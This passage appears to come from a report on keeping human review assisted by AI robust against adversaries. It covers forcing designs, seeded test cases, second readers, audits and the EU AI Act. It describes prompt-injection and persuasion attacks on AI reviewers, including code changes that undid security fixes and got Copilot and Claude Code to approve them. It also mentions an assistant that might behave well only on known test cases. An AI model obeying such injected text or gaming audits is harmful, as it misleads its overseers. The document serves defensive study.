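The formula also leaves out time limits, which can make assistance look worse than it is. Setting *u* = 0.20 assumes that the reviewer can read everything. If there is time to read only 40 per cent of the items, an unaided reviewer who picks them at random misses all the bad ones in the unread 60 per cent and a fifth of those in the items read, or 68 per cent in total. An assistant that directs the reviewer to the right items could reduce misses even if nobody opened an unflagged item (*s* = 1), as long as fewer than about 72 per cent of bad items were targeted.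 This comparison may be more realistic for the grant reviewer with a Friday deadline.

Unequal harm has the opposite effect, because M counts every missed item equally, while adversaries tend to target the items that matter most to them. Suppose only one bad item in 50 is targeted, but each targeted item would do 20 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Targeted items then account for 29 per cent of the possible harm. With the numbers from the illustrative example, the team would miss only about 9 per cent of bad items, less than half as many as the reviewer alone. But it would let through about 21 per cent of the possible harm, compared with 20 per cent for the reviewer.

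## Keeping the human's judgement independent and alert

Most of the damage in the illustrative example comes from *s*, the human's miss rate when the assistant is silent. If an organisation could cut *s* from 0.60 to 0.20, the miss rate of a reviewer working alone, the team would miss 18.5 per cent of targeted items instead of 54.5. Researchers have tested several ways to keep people's judgement independent and alert, though almost never against an attacker. Many measures change how readily people object, but few make them better at recognising a bad item, and most take up reading time.

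### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing began in medicine and aviation, with checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that make a doctor consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in 75 per cent of the meals.

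Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they clicked a button to see the suggestion, decided first and could then revise, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear. Another group had no AI. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. The last column is derived from the other two.

| Help from the AI | All meals (%) | Meals the AI got wrong (%) | Meals the AI got right (%) |
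|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 49 | 40 |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56 | 8 | 72 |
| Cognitive forcing | 57 | 27 | 67 |

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points, a fairly large effect (0.66 standard deviations). The share of participants who followed the wrong suggestion fell from 64 to 48 per cent (0.36 standard deviations). The three designs did not differ significantly. But forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to the AI's wrong suggestions. On a targeted item, a reviewer who behaved like these participants would still do much worse with the assistant than without it.

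Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An organisation that chooses the design its reviewers prefer may therefore choose the less protective one. Most of the benefit of forcing went to people high in "need for cognition", a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

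*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) found a clearer benefit among trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for each. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement. Half of the recommendations were misleading in this way. One group recorded a plan and a reason before seeing each recommendation, and another saw the recommendation first. Both groups answered twice, so a second look alone does not explain the difference between them.

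When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first had 1.91 times the odds of choosing the right plan and reason (95 per cent interval 1.41 to 2.59), enough to raise a success rate of 40 per cent to about 56 per cent. They did slightly worse when the advice was good, but that result is compatible with anything from a substantial loss to a small gain.

Other trials found no benefit. Making their own judgement first did not protect the 48 physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound study. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with a sample of 373 in which three forcing procedures did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

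The studies may conflict because Yan's trainees had to commit to a reason as well as an answer, whereas the physicians did not have to give a reason. Someone who has already written "the budget pays for staff who aren't named" has something specific to compare with the assistant's summary. But the studies differ in many other ways, and neither tested this explanation.

If a reviewer reads the original material and records a judgement before seeing the assistant's verdict, a compromised assistant can influence only the revision, as it did in the heart-sound study. An organisation could therefore keep the first judgement and send every item that the reviewer initially called bad to a second person, whatever the assistant's verdict. In the illustrative example, no more than 20 per cent of targeted items would then get past the first reviewer, however badly the assistant failed. None of these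 trials tested that rule, and the grant reviewer would need 50 hours to read all 200 applications. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that independent assessment may at least help people keep their diagnostic skills.

### Leaving out the verdict

An easier option is to show reviewers the evidence the assistant found but not its conclusions. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people fact-checked AI-written answers with help from an AI assistant. They relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and label, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

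The wording of advice also affects people's judgement. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and members of the public decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their decisions were not biased. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When a similarly biased algorithm gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

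These results suggest that an assistant should point the reviewer to specific evidence, such as page 4 of a budget, and let them decide what it means. But this protects better against commission errors, where the reviewer follows bad advice, than against omission errors, where the reviewer misses a problem the assistant didn't flag. A compromised assistant can leave out important evidence or fail to flag the item an attacker has targeted.

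### Warnings about doubtful advice

General training in the limits of AI seems to offer little protection. The physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a course on AI, but wrong advice still lowered their scores by about 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the drop among those who consulted it was about 20 points.

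In a second randomised trial, from 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested more specific warnings. The 72 physicians diagnosed six cases, and the AI's advice on three of them contained planted errors. A cue about the AI's reliability, combined with a rating of the advice on each case from three other models, raised scores by 7.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points.

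This is better evidence than most, because the trial tested physicians with deliberately wrong advice. However, the interval is wide, and the trial can't separate the effect of the general cue about reliability from that of the ratings. If the warnings work by helping physicians decide which advice to doubt, the ratings are probably more useful, because the general cue is the same for every case.

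The ratings are also the part that an attacker could influence, because they are AI output too. Attacks often transfer between models, so an application that deceives the grant assistant might also deceive the models that rate the assistant's advice. The reviewer would then see a wrong verdict with a reassuring rating.

People may find such agreement reassuring even when it carries no information. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which non-professional buyers judged used cars with advice from an AI that drew on several types of data. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 75 per cent whether the parts of its advice agreed or disagreed, but participants still treated agreement as a good sign. They received no feedback, so they could not have learned otherwise. An organisation that uses ratings from other models should therefore treat a bad rating as a reason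 to check, but should not skip the check because of a good one.

### Seeded test cases

A *seeded test case* is a known bad item that an organisation places among its normal work to measure or maintain attention. Airports have used them for years, and many countries require threat image projection, which adds a fake image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

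Airports use the system mainly for training and monitoring, but seeding can also change how people search. When bad items seem more common, a reviewer has reason to require less evidence before objecting. The formula for the best criterion, introduced with the prevalence effect, shows how large this shift could be. Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.12 reads all 200 applications in a batch, 10 of which are bad, plus some seeded bad ones, and sets the criterion to make as few errors as possible on everything they read. The table's counts include only the real applications, and its extra reading time assumes 15 minutes per seeded case.

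| Seeded cases | Share of bad items the reviewer meets (%) | Real bad items caught (of 10) | Real good items rejected (of 190) | Extra reading (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 53 | 25 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| 139 | 44 | 8 | 23 | 35 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling bad applications from good ones in every row. Seeding only makes them more willing to object, so they catch more frauds but also reject more honest applicants. That may still be worthwhile if a missed fraud does far more harm than a second look at a sound application.

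Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found roughly this pattern in two laboratory experiments with 34 participants each. In one procedure, two people searched every image for a simulated tumour or a letter, and a third person settled disagreements. In the other, only one person searched each image, which left time to add images that always contained a target, raising the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. Participants knew about the extra images and got feedback on them.

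In the experiment with more realistic tumours, seeding raised both hits and false alarms, and sensitivity was about the same as with two readers. Chen and Howe had hoped the results would justify a clinical trial, but concluded that they did not. Still, one reader with seeded images did about as well as two readers without them, for a similar workload, so the result doesn't show that seeding has no effect. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers.

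Becker and colleagues found a benefit without the extra false alarms. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 real images, only 10 per cent of which contained a T. Some students also saw 50 extra images, all containing a T, scattered among the real ones. Others saw 50 extra images, half with a T, in a single block midway through the task. Students got feedback only on the extra images. Both kinds of seeding helped them find more of the real targets. False alarms stayed below about 2 per cent in every condition, so a small rise would have been hard to detect.

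An eye-tracking experiment in the same paper suggests why false alarms stayed low. Seeding drew participants' attention to shapes that resembled the seeded target, but didn't make them inspect more of the image or accept weaker evidence. When participants searched for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the seeded images.

### Why seeded cases must resemble real attacks

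That last result is a serious problem for using seeding against an adversary. If the seeded grant applications all have inflated budgets, the reviewer may get better at noticing them but remain just as likely to miss an invented publication record. Chen and Howe describe a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44 per cent of bags did not help them find a gun in 1 per cent.

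An applicant who learns what the seeded cases look like can prepare a different kind of fraud. The organisation can vary the cases and model some on frauds it has discovered, but it can't copy one that nobody has seen. The cases also need to look like ordinary work, because reviewers who can recognise a test may be careful only during tests.

Seeded cases must also reproduce the assistant's failure. If the assistant correctly flags a seeded fraud, the reviewer's response measures only *f*, the human miss rate on flagged items. To measure *s*, the organisation must give the reviewer a bad application with the kind of clean summary a deceived assistant would produce. With 50 such cases and a true miss rate of 60 per cent, the estimate would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points. ICML's hidden markers tested whether referees had used a language model, not whether they could find a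 flaw.

This kind of test can still work when the assistant is compromised, because the organisation already knows the right answer and writes the misleading summary itself. The organisation must keep the list of seeded cases from the assistant, which could otherwise behave well on those cases alone. It must also remove every seeded case afterwards, so that a grant isn't awarded to a fictitious applicant.

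### Changing the mix of cases with feedback

An organisation that already uses test cases can change their effect without adding more of them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a commercial platform where people label medical images. The 290 participants looked for "blasts", which are cancerous white blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, and participants received feedback on these and won prizes based on how they labelled them. Blasts appeared in 20 per cent of the remaining images.

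When 20 per cent of the feedback images also showed blasts, participants missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the blasts in the images they were supposed to label and had a false-alarm rate of about 10 to 15 per cent. When the researchers raised the share of blasts in the feedback images to 50 per cent but kept the images to be labelled the same, misses fell and false alarms rose.

Epping and colleagues also asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no. They used the images with known answers to correct each person's probabilities, averaged nine people's answers, and then corrected the average in the same way. The correction has the form

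ln[f(p)/(1 − f(p))] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

where p is the stated probability, f(p) is the corrected one, and the known answers determine α and β. If α and β are both 1, for instance, an average of 35 per cent becomes about 59 per cent, and the group's verdict changes from "no blast" to "blast". With 20 per cent blasts in the feedback images, groups that answered yes or no missed 28 per cent of blasts. Groups with corrected averages missed about 9 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of only about 3 per cent. Correcting individual answers without correcting the average made things worse, since individual misses rose to about 60 per cent.

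The correction works when a group has noticed something but underestimates it. It would do little for a targeted item that nobody suspects. With the same α and β, it raises an average of 2 per cent to only about 5 per cent.

### Feedback and motivation

The experiment by Jones and colleagues showed that reviewers need feedback to discover that an assistant has become unreliable. But feedback on ordinary work can also teach them that bad items are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review this evidence in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In one experiment they describe, drivers showed a prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare, for road hazards only when they received feedback. In another, feedback made both novices and experts more reluctant to report rare blast cells, but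 without feedback, rarity had no significant effect on how readily they reported them.

A likely reason is that nearly all feedback on rare targets confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback on seeded cases partly avoids this problem because it tells reviewers how well they are doing without confirming one harmless item after another. In Becker and colleagues' study, the benefit of seeding seemed to come from the impression that targets were more common. They found that it did not come from the feedback.

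Kunar and colleagues tried to create a similar effect with false feedback. Their 60 participants, who had no medical training, searched 500 mammograms, of which 4 per cent contained a cancer. The researchers told some participants that most people missed 20 per cent of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40 per cent. These participants then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell cancers from normal mammograms did not change significantly. Telling people that they were doing better than average had no detectable effect. In a second experiment, false feedback about both kinds of error increased false alarms and did not reduce misses.

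An employer could hardly keep this up, since it involves lying to staff about their work. The same paper tested two honest alternatives. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced the prevalence effect in a search for letters but not in a search for cancers. Explaining the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers. Kunar and colleagues suggest that a pledge might help in work that isn't motivating in itself, such as checking fruit on a conveyor belt. Document review could be similar when reviewers never learn what harm a bad item does.

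Explaining why a check matters takes almost no effort and does not depend on the assistant. But the participants were novices in short sessions, and the experiments don't show how long the effect would last in someone who reviews applications every week.

Forcing people to look longer has been less successful. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Video-recording participants improved detection overall but did not reduce the prevalence effect.

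The prevalence effect disappeared when participants had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. It returned when they then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. A grant reviewer who must name the most doubtful claim in every application might therefore pick the right claim and still decide that it is fine. But a written record of that claim would give a second reader somewhere to start.

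### A second independent reader

Two people who each miss 20 per cent of bad items would both miss 4 per cent if their errors were unrelated, and 12 per cent if the correlation between their errors were 0.5. Chen and Howe cite a finding by Wolfe and colleagues that when one searcher misses a target, a second searcher tends to miss it too. Becker and colleagues consider the evidence on double reading inconclusive, because one experiment found that it reduced the prevalence effect and another found that it did not.

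The benefit of a second reader also depends on whether they use the same assistant. In the illustrative example, a second reader who works from the same assistant's output lowers the miss rate on targeted items from 54.5 to about 32 per cent, while one who reads the originals without an assistant lowers it to about 11 per cent. These figures assume that the two people's errors are otherwise unrelated, so the real benefit would probably be smaller. The comparison still shows how much protection an organisation loses by giving both readers the same summary.

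The organisation also has to decide what to do when readers disagree. A majority vote is a poor rule for rare items. When only 10 per cent of cells were blasts, individual participants in data analysed by Epping and colleagues missed 51.1 per cent of the blasts, and the majority verdict of seven people missed even more. If each voter is more likely than not to miss a bad item, adding voters makes the majority more likely to miss it. Letting any one reader's objection trigger a further check is safer, though it means more sound items are checked again. The Australian screening procedure that Chen and Howe studied works this way, with a third radiologist settling disagreements.

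Showing the reviewer someone else's opinion is a weaker form of the same idea. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three randomised experiments in which people saw an AI recommendation, sometimes with a second opinion. When the second opinion always appeared, people followed wrong AI advice less often but also rejected more good advice, whether the opinion came from a peer or another AI. When people could choose whether to ask a peer, they sometimes avoided rejecting more good advice. But a reviewer is unlikely to ask for a second opinion on a targeted item, because it doesn't seem to need one.

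A full second reading of the grant batch would take another 50 hours. Reading a random fifth of the applications without an assistant would take the second reader ten hours, but would lower the miss rate on targeted items only from 54.5 to about 46 per cent. Giving the second reader the applications where a mistake could do the most harm, such as those for the largest grants, would be more efficient, as long as the assistant doesn't choose them.

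Organisations may want to replace the second reader with AI. The MASAI trial suggests that this can be an improvement in ordinary conditions, but it is weak evidence about settings where someone prepares items to deceive the software.

### Workload limits and rotation

There is little evidence for limiting how long people work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no measurable fall in cancer detection during long sessions. The drop in refusals among Anthropic's testers suggests that limiting the number of approvals per session might help, but Anthropic did not randomly assign testers to shorter and longer sessions, so the result doesn't show that it would.

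A simpler reason to limit the number of items is that reviewers have limited time. Someone with ten hours can read 40 applications at 15 minutes each. If the organisation assigns that person 200, it has already chosen to rely on the assistant's word alone for most of them. No forcing procedure or pledge can change that, because these only work if the reviewer has time to read.

Rotation can mean alternating between work with and without the assistant. Switching off the software's fault detection made people more watchful in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulator, but the experiment ended with it still off, so it doesn't show whether they would have stayed more alert once it was back on. Regular unaided work might also preserve reviewers' skills and would give the organisation an up-to-date estimate of *u*, their miss rate without an assistant.

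Organisations can also rotate reviewers between queues, which would make it harder for an adversary to learn one reviewer's habits or to bribe the person who will handle a particular application. None of the experiments described here tested this. The drawback is that a reviewer who is new to a field may miss a fraud that a specialist would recognise.

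## Protecting the assistant and the evidence it handles

Forcing procedures and seeded test cases are meant to lower *s*, the human's miss rate on items the assistant did not flag. An organisation can also lower *a*, the assistant's own miss rate on targeted items, and arrange the work so that a deceived assistant does less damage. Researchers have tested some of these measures on AI systems, but the studies described here did not test them on people and an assistant working together under attack.

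### Cleaning the material

The first chance to stop an attack comes before the assistant reads anything. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026) proposes a design for a journal in which software first converts each manuscript to plain text. The software removes invisible text and characters, hidden file details and embedded programs. If the extracted text doesn't match what appears on the page, a person inspects the file for possible tampering. The journal keeps a record of everything the software removed.

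This kind of cleaning could also delete hidden markers like ICML's, so a conference that wants to use both would have to add its markers after cleaning. Cleaning also doesn't protect against visible persuasive text.

AI reviewers miss more flaws in code when the author's description presents the change as safe. *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to remove the description or to tell the AI to ignore it. The researchers prepared code changes that undid earlier security fixes. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that developers question directly, reviewed 34 of them. Claude Code, acting as an automatic reviewer with the settings of ten real projects, reviewed 17.

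Copilot failed to reject 12 of its 34 changes. When the researchers told it to ignore the title, description and messages and judge only the code, it rejected all 12. Claude Code approved 16 of its 17 changes, some only after the simulated attacker had revised the description. When the researchers removed the description, it rejected 11 of those 16. When they also told it to ignore the remaining messages, it rejected 16 of the 17. Claude Code missed the last flaw, which affected only unusual configurations, under every condition.

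These simple remedies produced large improvements, but the test did not measure false alarms. The researchers gave the two products only harmful changes, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. In a separate part of the study, four other models wrongly flagged 68 to 97 per cent of repaired files even when the request was neutral. Most of the rejections quoted from Claude Code name a specific flaw, which is somewhat reassuring. The simulated attacker also did not adapt to the remedies. A real attacker could move the persuasion to whatever the organisation leaves in place, so Mitropoulos and colleagues suggest also removing code comments and standardising names.

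Removing text is safer than telling the assistant to disregard it. Some of Claude Code's reviews still referred to messages it had been told to disregard. *MINE* (2026) describes a harder test, in which an attacker who knew how a new filter worked wrote injections to get past it. In shorter documents, 5 per cent of the injections got past the filter, while 61 and 80 per cent got past two defences that rely on reminders or instructions. In longer documents, 23 per cent got past the filter and more than 97 per cent got past each of those two defences. Two other defences blocked most attacks, but only by discarding the document, so the model correctly answered fewer than 10 per cent of the questions about the shorter documents. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

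Developers can also build the separation between instructions and data into the system, by giving each its own marked place in the input or by training the model to ignore instructions in the data. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) warns that cleaning and separation methods can take a lot of computation and may damage the meaning of the text. When *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) retested one training method, two simple kinds of attack still succeeded 38 and 22 per cent of the time. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), attackers have repeatedly adapted to and beaten defences that rely on a single mechanism.

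A filter that blocks whole documents can also block a sound application, because an honest applicant might attach a partner's letter without knowing that it contains an injected instruction. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* therefore argues for removing only the injected text. The organisation should still keep the original file, since the filter may remove something that matters.

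Persuasive text is harder to remove from grant applications than from code, because most of an application is persuasion. But the organisation could have one assistant check the budget table and staff list without seeing the pitch. The pitch then couldn't affect those checks, although a false figure in the budget still could.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

The grant assistant needs to read applications and write recommendations. It does not need permission to record verdicts, change its own instructions, send messages or remember one application while it reads the next. These limits follow a principle Dykstra calls *bounded delegation*, in which people decide in advance what an AI agent may do and on what evidence, and the agent has less authority when the evidence is weak. Starting a new session for each application would also stop an instruction in one from affecting how the assistant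 judges the next.

Tight permissions limit the damage from a compromised assistant, but they don't make its verdicts more accurate. For example, an applicant who attacks the assistant to get a summary that flags no problems doesn't need it to exceed its permissions, because writing summaries is already its job.

Boos would use only models that the journal can run on its own computers, mainly to keep manuscripts confidential, and would log the exact model version and prompt for every review. A supplier then couldn't change the model without the journal noticing. But such models are weaker than the leading commercial ones, as Boos acknowledges, and may be easier to manipulate. In the peer-review test by Li, Xiong and colleagues, for example, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B followed a hidden instruction far more often than GPT-5.4 did. A journal may therefore have to choose between confidentiality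 and resistance to attack.

### A second model and other checks

A second model from a different family can catch some of the first one's mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), all written by one model. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7 per cent.

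Some of that gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the strong outside model, and a cheaper outside model did no better than the original. Song also could not verify some records for the same-model reviews. The lesson is to choose a second model that reviews well, and not to rely on difference alone for protection.

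Agreement between models is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. When all nine models in Kohli's panel gave the same answer, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. Using a different type of AI does not guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of an AI judge built for scoring.

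Dykstra argues that two models with the same prompts, tools and data provide only redundancy. The second model should therefore read the original item, not the first model's summary, and work from separately written instructions. Ordinary software can do some checks without a language model, such as adding up a budget or looking for a duplicate application. Persuasive prose has no effect on this software, though an attacker can still supply false figures that add up. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends automated pre-checks of this kind for anything that doesn't require judgement.

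### Giving the reviewer an independent view

A reviewer who sees only the assistant's report can't tell what is missing from it. Each claim in the report should link to the page that supports it, and the reviewer's screen should load that page from the original file. If the assistant supplied the quotation instead, it could misquote the page or leave out the next sentence.

Links help a reviewer check what the assistant mentioned. For what it left out, Dykstra proposes a *residual unknown register*, a list of what nobody has verified or tested. A register for application 114 might show that the assistant checked the budget and eligibility but did not look up the applicant's publications. The assistant should not write this list alone. Separate software can record which pages the assistant received and whether it finished, so that the reviewer can distinguish "no problem found" from "not processed".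 These records can't show whether the assistant took proper account of a page.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing this kind of honesty by asking an agent to do something impossible, such as summarise a file that the tester has deleted. A sound assistant reports that it could not find the file. They also recommend checking an agent's summaries against the raw record of its actions, which would expose a summary that leaves out a harmful step. Someone has to choose which summaries to check, and the agent should not influence that choice.

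Boos's design also hides the assistant's conclusions. Three models score each manuscript, and manuscripts that pass go to three human referees, who see neither the scores nor the reasons for them. The models have instructions to treat the manuscript as data and to report any text meant to direct them. If a model reports such text, or a mismatch is found during cleaning, the manuscript goes straight to the editor, whatever its scores.

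With this separation, a manipulated score can get a weak paper to the referees but can't directly shape their reviews. The AI screening can still influence the decision in two ways. The referees know that every paper they receive has passed it, which may lead them to expect few serious flaws, and the editor sees the AI scores alongside the human reviews before deciding. Nobody has tried the design on real manuscripts. Boos proposes to test it first on papers with planted injections, then compare it with AI-only and human-only review.

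### Protecting the system around the assistant

Ditz and colleagues follow their threat model with six hardening measures. Intrusion detection looks for signs of a break-in, encryption protects data in storage and in transit, and network management filters out floods of requests. Transparency about what the system contains, for example through an inventory of its software and AI components, can help expose a tampered supply chain. Training prepares the oversight staff for phishing, threats and bribes. Red teaming means hiring people to attack the system and report its weaknesses.

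The researchers describe these six measures as a minimal set and did not evaluate them. Most of the measures keep intruders out, but a misleading grant application arrives through the normal submission form, and encryption does not stop it. Red teaming is the most useful of the six against such applications, because testers can submit their own misleading applications and see which ones pass.

Logs need protection from the assistant as well as from outsiders. Separate software should write them to storage that the assistant can't change. If the logs record each item's inputs, model version and result, then after an attack the organisation can find every other item that the same version handled and review it again.

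**Random audits.** Auditors can estimate how often the assistant misses bad items by checking a random sample of the items it didn't flag. Software that the assistant can't influence should draw the sample after the assistant has finished, so that the assistant can't take extra care over the items people will check. If auditors read *n* sampled items and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that the share of bad items among all unflagged items is below about 3/*n*, or 1 per cent when *n* is 300, provided that they would recognise a bad item.

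A single targeted item will usually escape an audit, as it would escape the spot checks in the first section. But if an attacker submits ten such items and auditors read one unflagged item in ten, the auditors have a 65 per cent chance of reading at least one of the attacker's items, and finding one may reveal how to find the others. The organisation can also use the trustworthy answers from audited items to look for mistakes that its models share, as Hossain and colleagues recommend.

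**Approvals.** *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that too many approval requests can make people review them less well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. Mitchell and colleagues propose reserving people's attention for decisions that need judgement, and letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole. The rejection rates for Claude Code's plans and single commands are consistent with this advice, but they do not prove that fewer approvals catch more attacks. A reviewer could also miss one harmful change in a large batch of harmless ones.

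The Singapore document would relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Tying the requirements to the damage a wrong decision could do would be safer, because a good record is little protection against an item designed to attack the agent.

Reversible decisions give the other checks time to work. If the grant organisation treats its approvals as provisional for two weeks, an auditor who finds fraud in that time can still stop the payment. Dykstra makes a similar distinction in computer security, where an agent might block suspicious traffic temporarily but need an operator to confirm a permanent change.

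**Monitoring the reviewers.** Mitchell and colleagues make two proposals of their own. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. This could happen without an attacker if developers train the agent on reviewers' approvals, since tired reviewers may approve whatever reads smoothly. They concede that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well. Their position paper reports no test of either idea.

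### A design for 1,000 items a week

Suppose a team receives 1,000 items a week, of which 50 are bad. A reviewer takes 15 minutes to read an item properly and misses 20 per cent of bad items, so reading everything would take 250 hours. Two models each flag 80 per cent of bad items and 10 per cent of good ones, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. These numbers are illustrative, and no study has tested the whole combination.

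| Layer | Failure it catches | Human hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software cleans every file; a specialist inspects about 10 suspicious ones | Hidden instructions, tampered files | 5 | Tested on AI systems only |
| People read the 100 items that could do most harm, without AI | Any failure of the assistant on those items | 25 | Proposed |
| Two models screen the other 900; people read the 164 that either one flags | Ordinary errors by one model | 41 | Tested for accidental errors |
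| People read a random tenth of the 736 unflagged items | Silent failures of both models | 18.5 | Proposed |
| Reviewers receive 10 seeded test cases | Inattentive reading | 2.5 | Tested, but not against attackers |
| Staff check logs and attack their own system | Tampering, unprocessed items, excessive permissions | 8 | Proposed |
| **Total** | | **100** | |

A fixed rule, such as one based on the amount of money requested, selects the 100 high-harm items, so the assistant doesn't choose which ones people read. The second model accounts for about 42 of the 164 flagged items. Only about 4 of those 42 are bad, and reading all 42 takes more than ten hours.

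The team would miss about 28 per cent of ordinary bad items. If it spent the same 100 hours reading 400 random items without AI, it would miss 68 per cent.

The team still misses only 20 per cent of targeted items among the 100 high-harm ones, because no AI is involved. But suppose that 40 to 73 per cent of targeted items among the other 900 get past both models, as in the earlier calculation from the prompt-injection competition. The team would then miss about 49 to 72 per cent of the targeted items in that group, so in the worst case it would do slightly worse than by reading at random.

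Making the models harder to deceive would help more than a larger audit. If better cleaning halved the worst-case share that gets past both models, the team would miss about 46 per cent of these targeted items instead of 72. Doubling the random audit would take another 18.5 hours a week and reduce the share missed only to about 67 per cent.

An attacker who learns the rule for high-harm items can ask for slightly less money and avoid the full reading. The team can make this harder by replacing the cut-off with random selection, in which an item's chance of a full reading rises with the harm it could do. Asking for slightly less would then only slightly reduce the chance of a full reading.

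## What law and official guidance require

The protections described so far are mostly voluntary. In the European Union, the AI Act will make some of them legal duties, but only for *high-risk* AI systems. These systems form part of certain regulated products or are used in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

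### Three articles of the AI Act

Article 14 deals with human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They can build the oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

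- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it, including for anomalies
- remain aware of the possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act stresses automation bias for systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions, as a reviewing assistant does. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They found little in the Act's drafting history to explain why it names only this one.

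Article 14 requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article does not specify whether both people may use the same assistant, although this greatly affects how much the second person adds.

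Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the protections must cover tampered training data and inputs designed to make the model err. A hidden instruction in an application probably counts as such an input. Truthful but flattering prose is harder to classify, since applicants are entitled to make their case. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

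Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. That figure helps people decide how much to rely on the system for ordinary items but may mislead them about items an attacker has targeted. The advertised accuracy may have similarly misled the physicians in the heart-sound study.

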